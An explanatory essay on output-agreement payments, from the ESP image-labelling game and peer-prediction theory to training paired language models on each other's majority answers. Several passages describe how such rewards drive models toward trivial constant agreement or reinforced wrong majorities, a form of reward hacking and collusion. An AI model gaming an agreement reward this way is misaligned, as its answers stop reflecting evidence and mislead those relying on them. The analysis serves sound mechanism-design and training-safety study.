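# Paying paired AI systems for matching outputs: incentive design, trivial agreement and collusion

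## What does it mean to pay two systems for giving the same answer?

The ESP game is an online game that produces labels for images. It pairs two strangers at random, shows both the same picture, and gives them points once they have both typed the same word. Neither player can see the other's guesses or send a message. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) gives the example of a photograph for which one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", and the other types "handbag" and then "purse". The pair scores on "purse", and the word becomes a label for the picture. The players are asked only to match their partner's words, not to describe the picture, but since the picture is all they have in common, the easiest way to match is to type a word about it.

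"Output agreement" is the general name for this kind of scheme: two players answer the same query separately, and both earn more the closer their answers are. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, gave it a formal definition. The designer announces a query and the set of answers it allows. Player 1 answers $a_1$, player 2 answers $a_2$, and each receives

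$$h(d(a_1, a_2)),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two answers and $h$ is a reward that falls as the distance grows. The distance can be almost anything that suits the task, so long as it is zero for identical answers and only for those, comes out the same in both directions, and never gets shorter by a detour through a third answer. Waggoner and Chen's own example is audio transcription. Two people each write down what they hear in a thirty-second clip, $d$ counts the single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other, and the reward is a constant minus that count. With a constant of 100 and transcripts seven edits apart, each player would get 93. For a yes/no question the formula shrinks to almost nothing: 1 if the answers match, 0 if they don't.

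The payment formula does not include the correct answer. This is the reason to use the scheme, but it also causes most of the scheme's problems. A designer with an answer key could pay each system for being right and would not need a second system for comparison.

Designers usually lack an answer key because making one is too expensive. Von Ahn and Dabbish wanted labels for most of the images on the web at a time when the only precise method was to have people write them by hand, which was tedious and very expensive. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, make the same point about crowdsourcing, where a requester hires many non-experts online to rate or classify things. A requester who checked every judgement would redo all the work, and Dasgupta and Ghosh think that checking a random subset is also very wasteful at the scale needed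 to get the incentives right. Sometimes the truth exists but isn't known until later, as with a forecast of next year's snowfall. Sometimes nobody can find out the truth, or there isn't one; *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives the example of a survey that asks people whether they have been involved in crime. For language models the reason is again partly cost, but Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, add that correct labels become scarcer as models take on reasoning that people can no longer reliably evaluate, a problem that money may not fix.

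### What a player observes and what it answers

The theory of these payments depends on distinguishing a player's *signal*, which is what it privately observes or works out about the question, from its *report*, which is the answer it gives. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe a worker who has to pick out objectionable images. She can look at each image, form a judgement and report it. She can also form a judgement but report something else, because she expects the other worker to disagree with her. Or she can declare every image clean without looking. The requester may not be able to tell from the reports alone which of these she did.

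A *strategy* is a player's rule for turning signals into reports, and it may involve chance. "Report whatever I found" and "always say yes" are both strategies. These terms apply a bit more loosely to a language model. Its signal is whatever it works out about the question before its final answer, and its strategy is the tendency, stored in its parameters, to give one answer or another in response to that signal.

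### From payment to training reward

People take part because they like points or need money. For a language model, the payment is a score used in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

A language model produces its text by drawing from a probability distribution, so the same question, put to it several times, can get several different answers. One round of training goes like this. The trainer draws a batch of responses to a question and gives each a number, the reward $r$. Then the training program shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward:

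$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r],$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many rounds, answers of the kind that scored well have become common and the others rare.

With an answer key, the trainer can give a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Without a key, the trainer usually uses a *pseudo-label*, an answer that a model has generated and that training treats as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the pseudo-label by a vote. It puts each question to one model many times, takes the most frequent final answer as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that ends in that answer and 0 to the rest, in effect rewarding the model for agreeing with itself. In the main experiments, the vote used 64 responses per question, and 32 of them were then used in the update.

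Yang and colleagues have two models that share no parameters answer the same questions separately. Each model's majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the other model, so a response earns 1 when it matches the partner's majority answer, and neither model's answers count toward its own target. The method collects all the answers and both labels before it updates either model. This is output agreement with the yes-or-no distance, except that each response is compared with the partner's majority answer instead of a single reply.

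Yang and colleagues' method updates the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If a model gives eight answers to a question and six match the label, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each matching answer then scores about +0.58 and each of the other two about −1.73, so the update pushes the model toward the matching answers and away from the others. If all eight match, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether the label is right or wrong.

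Wrong labels are a worry here because more voting does not eliminate them. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a vote can fail. The sample may be too small to show which answer the model favours, which drawing more responses fixes. Or the model may favour a wrong answer, in which case more responses only make the wrong label more certain. They argue that a trainer generally cannot detect the second failure without an outside source of truth, since a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can then make the problem worse, through a cycle in which a popular false answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round.

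### Two systems that are each right 80% of the time

A simplified version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's model shows what the payment does. Every question has the answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability. Two systems, A and B, each work out the right answer 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by A on a question doesn't change the chance that B gets it wrong. A match pays each system 1 and a mismatch pays 0.

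If both systems report honestly, they match when both are right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They also match when both are wrong, since there are only two possible answers, and this has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Honest systems therefore earn 0.68 per question on average, while systems that both always say "yes" earn 1.

| How the two systems answer | Chance of a match | Chance that a matched answer is right |
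|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| One honestly, one always "yes" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both always "yes" | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last column shows why agreement is useful. When both systems are honest, a matching answer is right 0.64/0.68 of the time, or about 94%, compared with 80% for either system alone. This calculation supports von Ahn and Dabbish's remark that a label on which two independent players agree is probably meaningful. A system can also expect to earn more by working honestly, as long as its partner is honest. If A's accuracy improves from 80% to 90%, its chance of a match rises from 0.68 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If A flips a coin instead, the chance drops to 0.5.

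Honest reporting by both players is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose A's signal is "no" and B reports honestly. B will also say "no" with probability 0.68, so A earns 0.68 on average by reporting "no" and only 0.32 by reporting "yes". Any departure from honesty lowers A's average payment, so this is a *strict equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's.

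Strictness is useful because it gives players a reason to prefer honesty. If a designer paid both players a flat fee whatever they said, honesty would still be an equilibrium, but only because lying wouldn't raise their pay. Reading the question wouldn't raise it either. Waggoner and Chen point out that always choosing (a) on a multiple-choice form may take less effort than answering truthfully if both pay the same.

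"Always yes" is also a strict equilibrium. If B says "yes" to everything, A earns 1 by doing the same and loses a point each time it says "no". "Always no" is a strict equilibrium for the same reason. Both are *uninformative*, meaning that the reports do not depend on the signals, so reading them would reveal nothing about the questions. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) notes that one set of payment rules can have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not identify which one the designer intended.

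Here the payment favours a constant answer over honest reporting, by 1 to 0.68. Better systems narrow the gap but don't close it, since two systems that are each right 99% of the time still match on only about 98% of questions when they answer honestly. The comparison also leaves out the effort of working out an answer, which a constant answer doesn't require. For this reason, Dasgupta and Ghosh hold that a good payment must reward blind agreement strictly less than honest reporting. Plain output agreement rewards blind agreement more whenever honest players sometimes disagree.

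A pair won't necessarily end up with both systems always saying "yes". If both start out honest, a system that switches to "always yes" on its own sees its average payment drop from 0.68 to 0.50, so switching first loses money unless each has reason to expect the other to switch too. The outcome therefore depends on how well the two can predict each other. Suppose A thinks there is a probability $q$ that B will say "yes" regardless of the question, and that otherwise B will be honest. When A's own signal is "no", reporting "no" earns $0.68(1-q)$ on average, while reporting "yes" earns $0.32(1-q) + q$. The second is larger once $q$ exceeds about 0.26, so A can do better by ignoring its own signal even when it expects B to answer honestly nearly three times out of four.

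The ESP game keeps its players below such a threshold mostly by pairing strangers at random and giving them no way to talk. Von Ahn and Dabbish foresaw that a large group might agree to type "a" for every image, say by posting the plan on a popular website, but thought it unlikely that two such cheats would often be paired. Players can sometimes arrive at a constant answer without communicating, though. Waggoner and Chen construct a small game in which two players begin with honest strategies and reason in turn about each other's best reply. Both end up giving one fixed answer every time, including in a case where both are certain that it is wrong.

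The errors of two language models can rarely be assumed independent, because the models may be copies of one model or have learned from much the same text. Two exact copies that always gave the same answer and were right 80% of the time would agree on a wrong answer the other 20% of the time, so their agreement would add nothing to what one copy could provide. Real pairs fall between fully independent errors and identical ones. Yang and colleagues found that, before training, models from the same family had more overlap in their errors than models from different families. During training, same-family pairs quickly reached high agreement, while mixed pairs continued to disagree on more of the problems.

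None of this requires a model to reason about its partner or try to cheat. In the toy case, the threshold of 0.26 corresponds to a system B that says "yes" to about 63% of questions when the truth is "yes" half the time. If a trainer rewards A directly for matching B's answers, then on questions where A's own working points to "no", answering "yes" will earn more reward on average, and training will make A answer "yes" more often.

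## What do two players reveal when only agreement is paid?

A player of the ESP game who recognises a woodcock in a photograph can type "woodcock" or "bird". "Woodcock" describes the picture better, but it scores only if the partner types it too, and many partners won't know what a woodcock is, so "bird" is safer. Waggoner and Chen, who use this example, conclude that when players choose their answers this way, output agreement elicits *common knowledge*, which is what both players know, both know that the other knows, and so on without end.

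*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reaches a compatible result with a different model. A player first decides how hard to think, then in what order to type her words. With low effort she comes up with only the most common words that fit the picture, and with high effort she comes up with all the words that fit. If players simply want to match quickly, low effort with the most common words typed first is a strict equilibrium for any set of word frequencies, unless all the words are equally common. Low effort is still the best reply to a partner who thinks hard but also types common words first. If players preferred to match on rare words, there would be an equilibrium in which both type their rarest words first, so players favor generic labels because of what earns points and not because of the pictures.

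### Working out what is common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen start from a finite set of possible *states of the world*. A state specifies every fact that matters, including what each player notices. Only one state is true, and both players begin with the same probabilities for each state. Each player has a *partition*, which sorts every state into exactly one group, and learns only which group contains the true state. That group is the player's signal. The player then rules out all states outside the group and scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones until they sum to 1.

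Suppose a picture can show a woodcock, a sparrow, a dachshund or a poodle. Player 1 is a birdwatcher who can't tell dogs apart, and player 2 is a dog breeder who can't tell birds apart.

| | Groups the player can distinguish |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | {woodcock}, {sparrow}, {dachshund, poodle} |
| Player 2 | {woodcock, sparrow}, {dachshund}, {poodle} |
| Common knowledge | {woodcock, sparrow}, {dachshund, poodle} |

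The last row is the *common-knowledge partition*, which mathematicians call the *meet* of the other two. It is the finest sorting that never separates two states that either player confuses. Two states belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them, where each link joins two states that at least one player can't tell apart. Here links join the two birds to each other and the two dogs to each other, but no link joins a bird to a dog. The players can therefore rely on each other for "bird" and "dog" and for nothing finer.

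The chain of links can make common knowledge much coarser than what both players know. Suppose two birdwatchers both recognise a woodcock, but neither is sure that the other can. The state now has to record each player's expertise as well as the bird. Player 1 can't distinguish the true state from one in which her partner sees only "some bird", and in that state her partner can't distinguish a woodcock from a sparrow. These two links connect the woodcock to the sparrow, so "woodcock" isn't common knowledge even though both players know it.

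The designer also has to specify what counts as a right answer. Waggoner and Chen use the term *query* for a rule that turns a player's beliefs about the state into an answer, such as "the most likely breed" or "the average snowfall you expect". A player can answer a query correctly while using less than it knows. On 2 August, someone who has to report the date can truthfully say "August" or "summer", but if she is reporting by season, she can't say "summer" one day and "August" the next. Waggoner and Chen describe such answers by how *specific* they are. The most specific answer uses everything in the player's signal, which is truthfulness in the full sense, and the least specific uses only the starting probabilities. An answer that uses only common knowledge falls somewhere between these extremes, or sometimes at the least specific end.

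### What output agreement guarantees

Waggoner and Chen's first theorem applies to any query and any arrangement of the players' information. If the reward strictly decreases as the two reports get further apart, there is a strict equilibrium in which both players give the answer that is correct given their common knowledge.

The proof is short. Each player can tell which group of the common-knowledge partition contains the true state, because the partition never separates states that one of the players can't tell apart. Both apply the same query to that group, so in every state their reports match, the distance between them is zero, and the reward is at its maximum. A player who reported anything else would create some distance and earn less.

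This argument doesn't depend on the shared answer being right. If the birdwatcher and the dog breeder both called birds "dog" and dogs "bird", they would match just as reliably, and a player who went back to the correct words on her own would lose points. So the theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. It also doesn't specify how much common knowledge they have. Take the two systems from earlier that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Whatever A's signal is, B's could be "yes" or "no", so the links join every state to every other and the systems' only common knowledge is the starting probabilities. In the equilibrium the theorem supplies for this pair, both systems give one fixed answer whatever their signals.

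Yet honest reporting was also a strict equilibrium for that pair, so output agreement can elicit more than common knowledge from some players. The second theorem shows, however, that no payment that works without checking the answers can guarantee a strict equilibrium more specific than common knowledge for every possible arrangement of the players' information.

Suppose player 1 can tell a woodcock from a sparrow and player 2 can't see the picture at all. Player 2's report can't vary with the bird. The payment depends only on the reports and on what the designer already knew about the players, so any report player 1 gives pays the same whether the bird is a woodcock or a sparrow. Player 1 might still name the right bird, but can't have a strict incentive to do so in both cases.

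The impossibility result applies only when the designer assumes nothing about what the players know. A designer who can assume, for example, that both players see roughly the same thing with independent errors may do better, and most other payment schemes in this field rely on a similar assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover a designer who can check a few of the answers.

The third theorem concerns uninformative equilibria, in which players ignore their signals, and it also applies to every payment rule that doesn't use verification. Without signals, the payment rule defines an ordinary game in which each player just picks a report. Any equilibrium of that game is also an uninformative equilibrium of the original game, because when a partner's report carries no information about the question, a player's own signal doesn't help to predict it, so the player has no reason to use the signal.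 Conversely, any uninformative equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of the game without signals. A game with finitely many players and answers always has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so a designer can almost never avoid uninformative equilibria.

This result doesn't establish that the uninformative equilibrium is strict, that players will reach it, or that it pays well. It does pay well in output agreement, but a designer can choose a payment rule under which a constant answer earns less than honest work.

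### Three states and a wrong answer

A guarantee that a good equilibrium exists is more useful if the players can reach it. Waggoner and Chen study one process for doing so, called *player inference*. Before anyone reports, a player starts from the truthful answer and works out the best reply to it, then the best reply to that, and so on. For some queries this leads to a bad result, as in the small game mentioned earlier, where both players settle on one fixed answer.

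In that game, two players each report whether something is more likely to be a star or a triangle. Each earns 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise. The game has three states.

| State | Probability | True value | What player 1 learns | What player 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Star | State 1 | State 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Triangle | State 2 or 3 | State 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Triangle | State 2 or 3 | State 3 |

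Player 1 can always tell the true value. If she is honest, she reports "star" in state 1 and "triangle" in states 2 and 3. Player 2 can tell only whether the state is 3. When he learns that it is 1 or 2, the probability of state 1 is 0.40/0.75, or about 53%, so "star" is both his honest answer and the one most likely to match hers. In state 3 he says "triangle".

Player 1 now reconsiders what to say when she learns "state 2 or 3". She is certain that the value is a triangle, but the probability of state 2 is 0.35/0.60, about 58%, and in state 2 player 2 will say "star". She is therefore more likely to match him by saying "star". She already says "star" in state 1, so her best reply is to always say it. Player 2's best reply is then to always say "star" too, and neither has any reason to change again.

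Both players now report a value that is true only 40% of the time, and in state 3 both know it is false. They also earn 1 on every question, whereas two honest players would match only in states 1 and 3 and earn 0.65 on average. Common knowledge doesn't distinguish the three states, since player 2 confuses 1 with 2 and player 1 confuses 2 with 3. The common-knowledge answer is therefore "triangle", which is true 60% of the time. Both players always saying "triangle" would also be a strict equilibrium with the same pay, but this line of reasoning doesn't lead to it.

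Longer chains of states can make the error arbitrarily large. In one example, a hundred states are arranged in a row, each with a probability of about 1% and slightly less likely than the one before. The value is a star in the first state and a triangle in all the others. Player 1 recognises the first state but confuses 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. Player 2 confuses 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. The lower-numbered state in each confused pair is slightly likelier, so once a player expects the other to say "star" in that state, "star" becomes the better bet for the whole pair. The effect passes down the row one step at a time until both players always say "star", although the value is a triangle about 99% of the time. This takes about a hundred rounds of reasoning about the other player, which is implausibly many for people typing labels for fun.

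The outcome is different if the players report an average instead of the likelier value. In Waggoner and Chen's version, the reward falls with the square of the distance between the two reports, so each player does best to report the number she expects her partner to give, on average. To apply this to the three-state example, we count a star as 0 and a triangle as 1, and start again with player 1's honest report.

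| Report | After the player's first signal | After the second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, honest | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2's best reply | 0.47 | 1 |
| Player 1's best reply | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Player 2's best reply | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Player 1's best reply | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Where the reports settle | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The reports converge on 0.60, the probability of a triangle given common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen use a 1998 theorem by Dov Samet about repeated expectations to prove that this happens for every average, whatever the players' information and whoever starts. They also prove that no output-agreement payment can guarantee the same for a median or a most likely value once there are three or more states. A small doubt about the partner moves a reported average only a little, but a 58% chance that the partner will say "star" completely flips a report of the most likely value. Exact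 matching on a yes/no question or on the final answer to a maths problem is all-or-nothing in the same way.

Even when the players converge on the correct common-knowledge answer, they discard everything they observed. In state 3, both players are certain of a triangle, yet both end up reporting 0.60.

### When honest answers are an equilibrium

For a yes/no question, honest matching is an equilibrium under a simple condition: each signal must make the same signal the partner's likeliest one. In symbols,

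$$\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{yes}] > \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{yes}] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{no}] > \Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{no}],$$

where the term after the bar is the player's own signal and the term before it is the partner's. In the earlier example, two systems with 80% accuracy satisfied this easily, by 0.68 to 0.32, because "yes" and "no" were equally common.

Paying only for agreement can fail to reward honesty when one answer is rare. Suppose two systems look for objectionable images, which make up one in ten, and each system is right 80% of the time. Each gets an "objectionable" signal on 26% of images, and both get it on 10%. A system with that signal therefore expects its partner to share it with a probability of only 0.10/0.26, or about 38%. It is more likely to match an honest partner by calling the image clean. If both systems do this, they call every image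 clean and their reports reveal nothing about the images. Honest reporting would be an equilibrium only if each system were right more than 90% of the time.

Even without the payment, a system with 80% accuracy would have good reason to discount its own alarm here, because only 31% of the images that trigger it are objectionable. With equal, independent error rates, the alarm becomes more likely right than wrong at exactly the accuracy where matching on it starts to pay. A designer may still want the raw signals, since several weak alarms about one image add up to good evidence, but the payment discourages players from reporting them.

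The damage is harder to excuse when the players differ in ability. If A's accuracy rises to 99% and B's stays at 80%, then when B gets an "objectionable" signal, the chance that A got one too is only about 31%, so B calls everything clean. A can then match B only by calling everything clean too, although A's "objectionable" signals are right about 92% of the time. A strong system paired with a weak one therefore loses its incentive to report what only it can detect, like the player in the second theorem whose partner can't see the picture.

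With more than two possible answers, the corresponding condition is what Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call *self-dominating* beliefs. After observing $o$, the player must consider $o$ the likeliest observation for the partner:

$$\Pr[o \mid o] > \Pr[x \mid o] \quad \text{for every } x \neq o.$$

This suffices because, if the partner is honest, a player who observed $o$ and reports $x$ earns $\Pr[x \mid o]$ on average, which by assumption is largest when $x = o$. The players don't need to start with the same beliefs or revise them in the same way. Each only has to know that the other's beliefs satisfy the condition.

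In Faltings and colleagues' example, a player at first thinks her partner will observe $x$, $y$ or $z$ with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. After she observes $z$ herself, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so she reports $z$. If observing $z$ instead changed them to 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35, it would still raise the probability of $z$ by a larger proportion than that of any other answer. But $y$ would remain the most likely answer, so output agreement would pay her to report $y$.

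Faltings and colleagues expect the self-dominating condition to hold when people believe they are observing the same thing, such as the number of customers in one restaurant at a given time, or the temperature at one place. It often fails for opinions. A customer who gets a faulty copy of a widely praised product may well think she was unlucky and most other buyers are satisfied. If she wants to match a randomly chosen buyer, she should say she is satisfied too. Matching payments thus tend to suppress the reports from which a designer would learn something unexpected.

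No payment based only on the reports can remove the need for conditions of this kind. Suppose two players start with different beliefs and observe different things, $x$ and $y$, but end up with the same beliefs about their partner. Each possible report then has the same expected payment for both players, so the same report is best for both, and at most one of them can be telling the truth by giving it. Faltings and colleagues conclude that no such payment makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every set of starting beliefs.

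Where the conditions do hold, players can still coordinate on something other than honest reports or a constant answer, such as a signal that takes little effort to obtain. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) contains a proof that, under output agreement, matching on this signal leaves no player worse off than honestly reporting what careful work reveals, and leaves at least one better off, even if careful work took no effort.

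### Graded evidence and yes/no answers

All of these conditions assume that a player's signal comes in the same few categories as the reports. But a teacher who marks an essay "high" or "low" has an impression that could fall anywhere on a scale, and she has to choose a cutoff. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, analyze output agreement when the signal is a number and the report is one of two words.

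In the main example, each grader's signal is the essay's quality, which is the same for all graders, plus an error specific to that grader. Quality and error are both random, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer announces a threshold $\tau$ and asks graders to report "high" if their signal is above it and "low" otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.1, honest matching passes the usual test if one treats "above 0.1" and "below 0.1" as the only two signals. A grader's partner shares her signal with a probability of about 0.64 if it is "high" and about 0.69 if it is "low". But a grader whose signal is 0.11 expects her partner's signal to be around 0.055, below the threshold, because on average half of any deviation from 0 is her own error. The probability that her partner will report "high" is about 0.48, so she does better to report "low", even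 though the instructions call for "high".

The usual test misses this because it averages over all graders above the threshold, including those with signals of 1 or 2, who are confident that their partner will agree. The incentive fails only near the threshold, where graders have the most doubt. In this example, every grader with a signal between 0.1 and 0.2 gains by reporting "low".

Once those graders switch, the effective threshold is higher than the announced one, and the same argument applies to the graders just above the new threshold. Frongillo and colleagues assume that only some of the graders adjust at a time, and give 0.13 and then 0.16 as plausible next steps. If everyone adjusted fully, the threshold would double each time, to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. After five doublings it would be 3.2, and only about 1% of signals would exceed it. The drift ends with graders marking every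 essay "low". If the designer had announced a threshold slightly below 0, the threshold would have drifted down instead, toward graders marking every essay "high".

Whether a threshold can last depends on a grader whose signal falls exactly on it. Let $G(\tau)$ be the probability that such a grader assigns to her partner's signal being at or below $\tau$. If $G(\tau)$ is more than one half, she prefers "low" and the threshold rises. If it is less than one half, she prefers "high" and the threshold falls. A threshold that graders will keep to must therefore satisfy

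$$G(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Given that a higher signal always makes a "high" partner likelier, any threshold that satisfies this equation is an equilibrium.

With the bell-curve signals there is only one such threshold, at 0. A teacher who wanted to mark only the best fifth of essays "high" couldn't hold graders to that standard by paying them to agree. Even the equilibrium at 0 is *unstable*, meaning that after a small disturbance the graders' adjustments move the threshold further away. Because $G$ rises through one half at 0, a threshold slightly above 0 keeps rising and one slightly below it keeps falling. The two constant answers are also equilibria, and they are stable. Frongillo and colleagues argue that only stable equilibria should be expected in practice, since a designer never knows the distribution of signals exactly and so will set the threshold slightly wrong.

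This result is more pessimistic than an earlier one. *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) models a population in which strategies that earn more become more common, and asks how many starting mixtures of strategies lead to honesty. Its players can choose only among a few whole strategies, such as being truthful or always giving one answer. Under those conditions, honesty can survive some dishonest partners, as it did in the 80% example while "always yes" partners stayed below about 26%. Even in this model, the useful equilibria of output agreement were less robust than those of some other payment rules. Allowing players to misreport only their borderline cases removes the margin of safety altogether, because a grader can then gain on the doubtful cases while staying honest on the clear ones, where honesty pays.

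As in the earlier training example, the players don't have to reason about their partners for the drift to occur. A player that only shifts its borderline answers toward whichever report has been earning more should move in the same direction. However, Frongillo and colleagues' evidence is mathematics and numerical examples, and they acknowledge that their equation for the drift simplifies how a population with mixed thresholds would behave. They focus more on where the threshold ends up than on how it gets there.

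The result also depends on how the signals are distributed. Making the shared bell curve lopsided shifts the unstable equilibrium but doesn't stabilise it. Signals that form separate clusters can make a threshold stable. Frongillo and colleagues tried a case in which both graders' signals come from the same bell curve, which is equally likely to be centred on −1 or 1. When the curves are narrow enough, the threshold at 0 becomes stable, because a grader whose signal is slightly above 0 has good reason to think that the upper curve produced both signals. In effect, the graders are answering a yes/no question again. Three narrow curves, centred on −2, 0 and 2, give two stable thresholds, at −1 and 1. Constant answers remain stable in these cases, but if the threshold starts close enough to a gap between clusters, the designer can expect it to stay there. Output agreement is therefore safer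 for questions whose evidence falls into distinct kinds than for questions of degree, although the designer doesn't control which sort of evidence the players will have and often can't tell in advance.

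## How did people play when they were paid to agree?

The ESP game went online on 9 August 2003, and 13,630 people played it in the first four months. Von Ahn and Dabbish report that these players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80% of them played on more than one day, and 33 played over 1,000 games each, which takes more than 50 hours. Each pair had two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 images, and pairs averaged 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock for 31 days could have put one label on each of the 425 million images that Google then indexed.

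Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the quality of the labels in three ways. They searched for ten randomly chosen labels, including "car", "dog" and "smiling", and every image that came back made sense for its label. They also asked 15 people who hadn't played to type the six words that best described each of 20 images. For every image, the group typed at least five of the game's six labels, and the three words they typed most often were all among the labels. Finally, 15 other people looked at six labels for each of 20 images. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and thought that only 0.1 had nothing to do with it.

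So people who scored only by matching did describe the pictures. But the checks were small, and the 20 images came from those with more than five labels, which excludes pictures on which few pairs had agreed. The checks also tested whether the labels were correct, and a correct label can still be too general to help someone find a particular picture.

### Taboo words and other defences

The first word a pair agrees on is often very general, such as "man" or "picture". Von Ahn and Dabbish therefore made each agreed word a *taboo word* for that image. Later pairs couldn't type it, its singular or plural, or any phrase containing it. The game displayed up to six taboo words per image, and a match earned more points when an image had more of them (von Ahn 2006, *Games with a Purpose*).

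Banning the easiest answer doesn't give two strangers more knowledge in common. Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested "theme rooms", where players would share more of it. Students at one university might label a photograph with a professor's name, while a random pair would type "man". Liu and Miao note that the ESP approach was impractical for music because two players rarely described a clip in the same words. In TagATune, a later game, each player instead described a clip and then guessed whether both had heard the same one.

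The designers also guarded against players who might agree on a word in advance. Games started only every 30 seconds, so friends who logged in together would rarely become partners, and partners had to have different IP addresses. If many people began typing "a" for every image, the average time to a match would drop sharply. The designers could then pair players with recordings of games played before anyone did this.

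Von Ahn and Dabbish also considered banning a word for the rest of a session once a pair had matched on it. Cheats could get around this by typing "one" for the first image, "two" for the second and so on. To stop them, the game could require several pairs to agree on a label before accepting it. A false label would then be accepted only if the same image came up in the same position in several cheating pairs' games. The version they tested accepted a label from a single pair.

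### A player that never saw the picture

Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, tested how much a player needs the image by writing a program that played Google's version of the game without it. The program saw only the taboo words. From the labels on other images it had learned which words tend to appear together, and it scored each candidate word $t$, given the set $T$ of taboo words, by

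$$P(t \mid T) \propto P(t) \prod_{s \in T} P(s \mid t).$$

Here $P(t)$ is how common $t$ is as a label, and $P(s \mid t)$ is how often an image with the label $t$ already had the label $s$. For example, when "car" and "suv" were off limits, the program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched.

In 205 test games with randomly assigned human partners, the program found a match on 69% of 1,335 images. On the 1,105 images with at least one taboo word, it matched on 81%. It typed about four words per image, and the matching word was usually the second or third its partner typed, so its matches didn't depend on people typing a long list.

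These figures imply that the program matched on only about one in ten of the 230 images without taboo words. Its clues came from earlier players, who had seen the picture. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the first label on an image is worthless. But once an image has a label or two, a player can usually match a human partner without looking at the image, so a further match is weak evidence that both players looked.

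The labels also overlapped heavily. Of 496 images with the label "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and colours made up over 10% of the taboo words. Robertson and colleagues measured how much information each label added, in *bits*. A word with probability $p$ under their model carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so more predictable words carry fewer bits. The first label on an image carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth carried 7.5. Taboo words forced players to find a new label, but they also made that label easier to predict.

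Even 7.5 bits corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 180 of predicting the exact word on which two people would agree. The program had an easier task, which helps explain how it matched on 81% of images. It could type several words, and only one had to match any of the several that its partner typed.

Within a single turn, people's suggestions became more informative, rising from 8.7 bits for the first word to 11.7 bits for the fifth and later words. Players could think of less obvious words, but when they matched on an obvious one, the turn ended before they typed the others.

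### Paying more for rare matches

Google had already tried to reward specific words by giving between 50 and 150 points for a match, but this hardly changed the best way to play. Robertson and colleagues ran their program both to maximise matches and to maximise points, and the two versions chose the same first word 95% of the time. They proposed instead awarding points in proportion to how many bits of information a label added. "Red" would then earn little on an image already labelled "sunset" and "sky", and more on one labelled "face" and "nose". They also suggested requiring a delay of, say, ten seconds before a common word could count as a match, but they didn't try either change on players.

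Jain and Parkes found that players who want a quick match do best to type common words first. They assumed that every match is worth the same and that players draw from a fixed list of words that all fit the image. They also assumed that each player thinks of the same number of words from the list and knows which are more common.

Suppose the list is "bird", "beak" and "woodcock", from most to least common, and each player thinks of two words. The partner thinks of "bird" and "beak" with probability 0.6, "bird" and "woodcock" with probability 0.3, and "beak" and "woodcock" with probability 0.1, and types the more common word first. If the player thinks of "bird" and "woodcock", typing "bird" first gives an immediate match 90% of the time. Typing "woodcock" first never does, because the partner never types it first. Either order produces a match by the second word, so the only advantage of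 typing the more common word first is speed.

The equilibrium in which both players type their rarest words first requires that rarer matches are worth more, that speed doesn't matter, and that both players have put in the same effort. Under these conditions, even a player who could see the partner's words wouldn't gain by changing the order of their own. Whether players put in high effort depends on the size of the rewards as well as their ranking. Jain and Parkes prove that high effort is an equilibrium under two conditions. Word frequencies must follow *Zipf's law*, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k^s$, with $s$ at least 1. Each step to a rarer word must also either add a fixed number of points or multiply the points by at least two.

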